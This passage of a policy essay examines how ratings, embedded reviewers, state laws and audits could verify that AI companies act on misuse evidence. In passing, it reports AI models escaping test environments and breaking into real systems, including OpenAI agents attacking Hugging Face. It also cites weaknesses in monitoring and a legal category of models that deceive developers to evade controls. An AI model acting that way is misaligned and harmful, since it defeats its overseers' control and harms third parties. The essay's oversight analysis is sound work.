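The result also depends on how common working loops are, which nobody outside the companies knows. If only 10 of the 100 companies had one, there would be 18 false descriptions and 5 true ones, so a described loop would have only a 22% chance of being real.

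The next table goes back to 50 companies with a loop and 50 without, and changes what they write.

| Situation | Companies with a loop that describe it | Companies without a loop that claim one | Chance that a described loop is real | Chance that a silent company has a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |
| Companies learn to write for the rating | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
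| Companies write less for fear of fines | 25% | 10% | 71% | 45% |
| Outside checks deter most false claims | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

Suppose companies learned to write for the rating, so that 85 of the 100 frameworks described a loop and 40 of those descriptions were false. Average scores would rise a lot without any change in practice, and a reader could learn almost nothing about a company's practice from its description.

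A company could easily write its framework to score well, because SaferAI publishes the passages behind each mark along with suggestions for improvement. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework with the best current provision on every criterion would score 54%, compared with 34% for the leading company. They use this figure to show that better frameworks are feasible, but a company could copy those provisions from its competitors without changing what its staff do. Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for the sake of their reputation.

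There is little sign so far that companies write about feedback to raise their scores. SaferAI gives its criteria on novel risks so little weight that a company gains almost nothing by writing for them, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI mostly removed promises in this area when they rewrote their documents. Fear of fines may influence companies more than the hope of a better score. If that fear halves the number of descriptions of feedback loops, both among companies that have a loop and among those that don't, a described loop is as likely to be real as before, but the absence of a description becomes weaker evidence that a company has no loop.

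These figures concern only whether a loop exists. If 10 of the 25 truthfully described loops in the original example regularly led to wrong conclusions, only 15 of the 35 descriptions (43%) would come from companies that handle their evidence well.

### Is missing text a failing in itself?

In response to the complaint that it underrates companies that disclose little, SaferAI says it chose criteria for what it thinks companies should document publicly, because frameworks exist so that outsiders can hold companies to account. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability, but they regard this exposure as part of the purpose. On this view, a company that omits its process from its framework has failed at something important, even if the process is excellent.

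The reply is convincing on accountability. If a company hasn't written down how it will respond to a serious misuse case, outsiders have no standard for saying it did the wrong thing. The company can also drop an unwritten practice without anyone noticing, perhaps when a manager leaves or a competitor releases a stronger model. Regulators and customers can correctly take a low mark as a sign that they have little to hold the company to.

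But the reply doesn't help a reader who wants to know which companies learn from misuse. In the original example, more than a third of the silent companies did learn from it. Stelling and colleagues are careful about this, writing that a low score means the framework, "taken at face value", probably describes inadequate risk management. Semafor was less careful in its article about the July 2025 ratings, which had the headline *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, although SaferAI had read only frameworks.

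Companies can also have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This justifies withholding the signals that make a monitor flag an account, but not who receives a serious case, how soon that person must consider it or where the company records the outcome, since an attacker would learn nothing useful from these details. SaferAI therefore has a stronger case for marking companies down for silence about feedback than for silence about detection methods.

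Legal liability is harder to dismiss as a reason for publishing little. A company that takes its promises seriously may be more reluctant than a careless one to publish a promise it might accidentally break. If that happens often, the companies with the best practices have some of the least detailed documents. SaferAI could still be right that these companies should publish more, but its scores would be a poor guide to what they do.

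### What reviewers found inside

Reviews by people with inside access offer some evidence about whether public documents make a company's internal process look better or worse than it is. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, both drawing on the unpublished version.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rater who saw only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring.

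The review concerned misbehaviour by Anthropic's models, not misuse by customers. Anthropic might handle misuse better or worse than it monitors its own models. Still, the public version left out evidence that changed the reviewers' view, even though it was 186 pages long and came from the company that both SaferAI and FLI scored highest.

METR's other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerned the danger that AI speeds up AI research too much for safety work to keep up. In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the unpublished version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from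 one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had also used unpublished material to review Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents.

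These findings all make the companies look worse than their public documents did, but they are weak evidence that companies generally overstate their practice. Reviewers look for weaknesses, and they have examined very few companies. A company with excellent practice and thin public documents would have to invite reviewers in before anyone could discover that SaferAI had underrated it.

Companies sometimes disclose failures themselves. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. The failure led Anthropic to retroactively raise its published rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". An outsider would not have learned of the gap during those months by reading Anthropic's policy or interviewing its staff,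 because the staff didn't know about it.

Preparing evidence for a reviewer can reveal a failure. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and, in July 2026, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These incidents came from testing, but a company could just as easily miss misuse cases when searching its customer logs.

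### The terms of access

The company still decides what a reviewer with inside access can see and publish. For the October review of misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues read only the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it, which would have left readers with no review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

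For the review of AI research, METR received the private report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. This protection is useful, although Brinsa complains that the public still "got the verdict without the evidence". Readers who can't check the evidence have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR doesn't accept payment for this work and has less reason to flatter the company.

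Anthropic widened the access in October 2026. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, but it can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

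OpenAI's programme is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

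Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to assess OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It set out its terms in unusual detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

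- OpenAI approves the staff, covers computing costs and pays no fee.
- Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted findings.

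The ban on publishing results about internal models could hide a serious problem from the public, but the board committee would still learn of it. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Critics, including Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise, though Mowshowitz welcomes its choice of organisations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment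 exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

Access to staff and their messages matters a great deal for judging feedback. An official procedure may state that analysts send serious misuse cases to the owner of the risk assessment. A reviewer can more easily find out whether they do, and whether the owner replies, from internal messages and from staff who can speak freely. A reviewer who sees only approved documents and employees has a better view than SaferAI, but could make the same mistake of assuming that a written process works in practice.

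### Has anyone followed a misuse case?

None of the METR work described here has examined how findings about customer misuse reach a company's risk assessments. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, covering sabotage, misalignment and automated research. METR staff have also tested how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor AI agents inside their own companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared unpublished information about their models and how they used and monitored AI internally, and approved what METR could disclose.

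METR's plans focus on the same dangers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers whether a developer's models are misaligned, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much they speed up AI research. It also includes a method for analysing internal incidents, which resembles the work that feedback requires. However, those incidents involve the developer's own AI systems, not customers.

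Apollo's and Transluce's projects at OpenAI also concern model behaviour. SecureBio has the most relevant expertise for cases like the biological research with Claude, but that expertise alone does not give it a mandate to examine how Anthropic handles them.

The argument for inside access applies equally to misuse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model, including how a company responds to concerning behaviour, as on the model itself. A reviewer could choose twenty serious misuse cases from a company's records, find out who received each one, and check whether that person changed the risk assessment or gave a reason for leaving it unchanged. METR's staff at Anthropic may already have most of the access they would need. Such a review would reveal nothing about Meta,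 which has the strongest written promise on feedback but is outside both companies' programmes.

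## Could reporting laws and audits let outsiders check the process itself?

Laws can cover companies that would never agree to an outside review. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is already in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice. Governments will learn more about serious incidents under the state laws, but these mainly require a company to report what happened, not what it changed afterwards. Illinois will also require a yearly audit from 2028, which could go further.

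### Which incidents companies must report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The amended RAISE Act in New York, set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage
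- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Illinois uses nearly the same list, and most post-deployment evidence falls outside it. The scientists who used Claude for risky biological research harmed nobody, as far as Anthropic knows, so their cases would not qualify. The hypothetical ransomware customer would not qualify either, because the developer caught him while he was still probing networks. The developer would not have to report that case to any government, even though it overturned an assumption in the developer's risk model.

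The reporting threshold is high because a state office that received every account ban would have no time to read the important cases. The laws are also meant to alert the authorities to emergencies. But a company learns mostly from failed attempts and small incidents, which a threshold of death or injury leaves out.

The reports also contain little. In New York and Illinois, a developer must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to say whether it revised a risk model, threshold or safeguard.

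### What each regime requires

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Incident reports | What the public gets | Would it show that evidence changed a risk assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign; the rules behind it enforceable from 2026 for new models | Set deadlines for serious incidents | Model reports go to the AI Office, not directly to the public | Possibly, to the AI Office |
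| California, SB 53 | In force | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Framework changes; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | Only if the company changes its framework and explains why |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework changes with a justification; a yearly summary from 2028 | As in California, unless the office adds rules |
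| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Framework changes with a justification; redacted audit reports; a yearly summary from 2029 | Perhaps, through the audit |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring developers to use post-deployment evidence in their risk decisions. It sets out safety and security commitments for providers of the most advanced models. According to the law firm BCLP, the code calls for post-market monitoring and for a risk assessment that responds to the risks a provider identifies. Providers that sign must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, before release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the report covers the risk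 assessment and the safeguards. The AI Office could therefore compare the assumptions a company made before release with what happened later. Other outsiders could do so only if the company published both.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the rules behind it are part of the EU's AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

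California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule. In all three states, the incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public gets only a yearly summary of anonymised, combined figures. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. Such a summary might show that the state reviewed four incidents, but not which companies had them or what those companies did next.

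All three states also require companies to assess the risks of using their own models internally and to send summaries to the government, normally every three months. These summaries would be a natural place to report that new evidence had changed an estimate, but they cover only internal use, so companies need not mention customers in them.

New York's act lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, and explicitly mentions information from after a critical safety incident. The office could require each developer to report, for example 60 days later, what it had concluded and changed. It could probably also ask about smaller cases, since the act allows any further reporting that would help safety and transparency. California also has choices to make, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects them to matter in the rest of the United States and abroad.

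### When a promise becomes a legal duty

The rules on frameworks may matter more for feedback than the incident reports. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must describe how it revisits its framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reports the same 30-day deadline in California. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that California and New York require identical frameworks.

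A company's justification could show that evidence from use had changed a threshold, if the company gave that as its reason. A rule of this kind would also have required Google DeepMind to explain why it cut its list of monitoring evidence to three words, if the cut counted as material. But a company can revise a risk model or an estimate without changing its framework, and it would not have to justify that revision.

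In New York or Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. This makes a written promise to use post-deployment evidence enforceable. Meta promises to update its framework based on what it sees in use, so it could be penalized for ignoring that evidence. Google DeepMind could hardly be penalized for doing the same, because it says only that its framework "may be updated." The laws let each company decide how much to promise, but promising more slightly increases its risk of a penalty.

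Enforcement is also easier when outsiders can see that an expected document is missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported this as a possible breach of SB 53. But if a company receives a misuse case and never reconsiders the risk, outsiders have no missing document to notice.

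### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The suit could still rely on SB 53, because a claim under the unfair competition law can rest on a breach of another law.

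SB 53 would have been a weak basis for a case about the attack itself. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

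The dispute shows how hard it can be to get a company's internal record of what went wrong, although the attack came out of testing and so is not post-deployment evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

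No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even by OpenAI's account, the state and the company disagree about how much OpenAI has to hand over. A law that specified in advance what developers must hand over would reduce such disagreements.

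### What an audit could add

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Earlier drafts of New York's act required an audit, but the final version does not (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

As passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors considerable access. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on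 frameworks, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the framework commits the company to sending misuse cases to the risk team, the auditor could trace a case through the company. If the framework mentions monitoring only vaguely, the auditor can stop after confirming that the company monitors something. The assessment of internal controls lets a determined auditor check more, because it covers whether senior staff have the power to carry out their duties. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the person responsible for the cyber risk assessment can change it when a misuse case arrives.

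In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to have an outside reviewer check roughly once a year whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. The review would not cover whether the procedures had good results.

In the ransomware example, a procedural auditor would look for the analyst's message to the manager, the manager's decision and the entry in the risk register. If all three exist and the dates are right, the company would pass, even if the manager had spent five minutes on the case and wrongly concluded that the free program made no difference.

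An auditor would have to redo some of the work to find out whether a company had learned the wrong lesson. Independent specialists could analyse a sample of closed cases without seeing the company's conclusions, then compare their findings with the company's. They could also check whether the following year's misuse fitted the revised risk model. This costs more than the other audit and requires experts in hacking or biology, who may disagree with the company for good reasons.

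A procedural audit has to start with the misuse team's records, because a sample from the risk team's own log can't reveal cases that never reached it. Suppose one in ten serious cases never reaches the risk team. If the auditor picks 20 serious cases at random from a large set in the misuse team's records, the chance of finding at least one missing case is 88%. If only one in twenty goes missing, the chance falls to 64%.

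Illinois does require companies to follow up and report back in one case, when staff raise warnings. Companies must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report a substantial danger anonymously through an internal channel. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken, and its directors must normally see the reports and responses every quarter. An analyst whose misuse case had disappeared could use this channel if the danger was serious enough. The public would not see the reports or responses, and the audit does not cover this part of the act.

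### A disclosure that a rater could check

A company could show outsiders its process without giving them internal access by publishing a few figures and a dated log every six months. A "finding" would be any case that an analyst judges in writing to be relevant to an assumption, threshold or safeguard in a risk assessment. The figures below are invented.

| Item | January to June |
|---|---|
| Cases the misuse team analysed in depth | 240 |
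| Findings sent to the risk team | 36 |
| Findings with a written decision | 33 |
| Findings that led to a reassessment | 12 |
| Reassessments that changed something | 7 |
| Median time from detection to decision | 19 days |
| Age of the oldest finding without a decision | 71 days |

The median counts the three undecided findings as slower than all the others. Otherwise a company could improve its figure by leaving the hardest cases open. The log would have an entry for each of the 12 reassessments, such as these four:

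| Date of decision | Days since detection | Finding | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 23 | A free program lets people without hacking skills turn the model's answers into an attack | Revise the ransomware risk model, which assumed a skilled human |
| 3 April | 31 | Criminal groups try to use the model for ransomware four times as often as assumed | Lower the benchmark threshold from 60% to 55%, because more attempts mean more expected damage |
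| 20 May | 6 | A new jailbreak gets past the filter in one language | Retrain the filter but keep the risk model, which already allows for short-lived jailbreaks |
| 9 June | 40 | Questions about toxic chemicals double | Change nothing, because nearly all the new users work in industrial safety |

The April entry records the kind of recalibration that SaferAI's criteria leave out. The June entry matters because it lets outsiders tell a company that considered the evidence and changed nothing from one that never looked at it.

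A rater could check the log against other documents. Anthropic's September report, for instance, mentioned no change to the company's cyber risk assessment after its findings on unskilled hackers. With a log, a rater could look for an entry on those findings and, if there was none, ask why. A rater could also check that the changes in the log appear in the next version of the framework or Risk Report. If a company announced a threshold of 55% in April and still used 60% in September, one of the documents would be wrong.

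Raters could score whether a company accounts for every finding, explains its decisions and keeps to its own deadlines. They should not give marks for a high number of findings or changes, because a company with few of either might have good safeguards or might barely look for problems.

The state laws would make such figures more credible than most voluntary statements. New York and Illinois prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements reasonably and in good faith. A company that made up its median could therefore face a penalty if someone discovered the fabrication.

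### Objections to the disclosure

Companies could object that the log would help attackers. A description of a successful jailbreak might let others copy it, and a count of zero findings about biology might suggest weak monitoring there. The company could hold back an entry until it had fixed the weakness, and combine the counts for several kinds of risk. It could also redact details and say why, as New York and Illinois already allow for the documents they require. The published entry would then contain less information than many of the case studies Anthropic and OpenAI choose to release. Attackers would still learn roughly how long the company takes to reconsider a risk, but the company can ban an account or block a method long before it finishes reconsidering.

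Box-ticking is a more serious problem. Once a rater counts written decisions, staff have a reason to write them quickly, and a manager with 36 findings to close may copy the same two sentences into each. The figures alone can't prevent this, but published reasons make it easier to notice, because readers can see when the explanations are alike and an auditor can redo a sample of the cases. Without the auditor's check, the disclosure would mostly show that a procedure exists and that staff follow it, which is still more than outsiders can see now.

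A company could also pad its log with trivial cases. If the invented company sent the risk team another 164 routine account bans and closed each within a day, it would have 200 findings, and its median time would fall from 19 days to one day at most. But the share of findings that led to a reassessment would drop from 33% to 6%, so a careful reader would notice. To hide the padding, the company would have to reassess the trivial cases too, and its log would fill with entries that plainly didn't matter. Publishing a separate median for the findings that led to a reassessment would remove most of the benefit of padding.

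The opposite trick, classifying inconvenient cases as routine, is harder to catch. The company's log would be short, with excellent figures, and its public documents might contain no sign of the omitted cases. An auditor could find them by sampling the 204 cases that the misuse team analysed but did not pass on.

Lawsuits may deter companies more than any of this. California accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, and a dated log could give a plaintiff evidence of such a failure. It could equally help a company prove that it had acted promptly. States could reduce the deterrent by taking the full log in confidence, as they do with incident reports, and requiring the company to publish only the figures and shortened entries. But in Illinois, incident reports also go to the attorney general, who can sue, so a company there would still be giving its log to a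 potential plaintiff.
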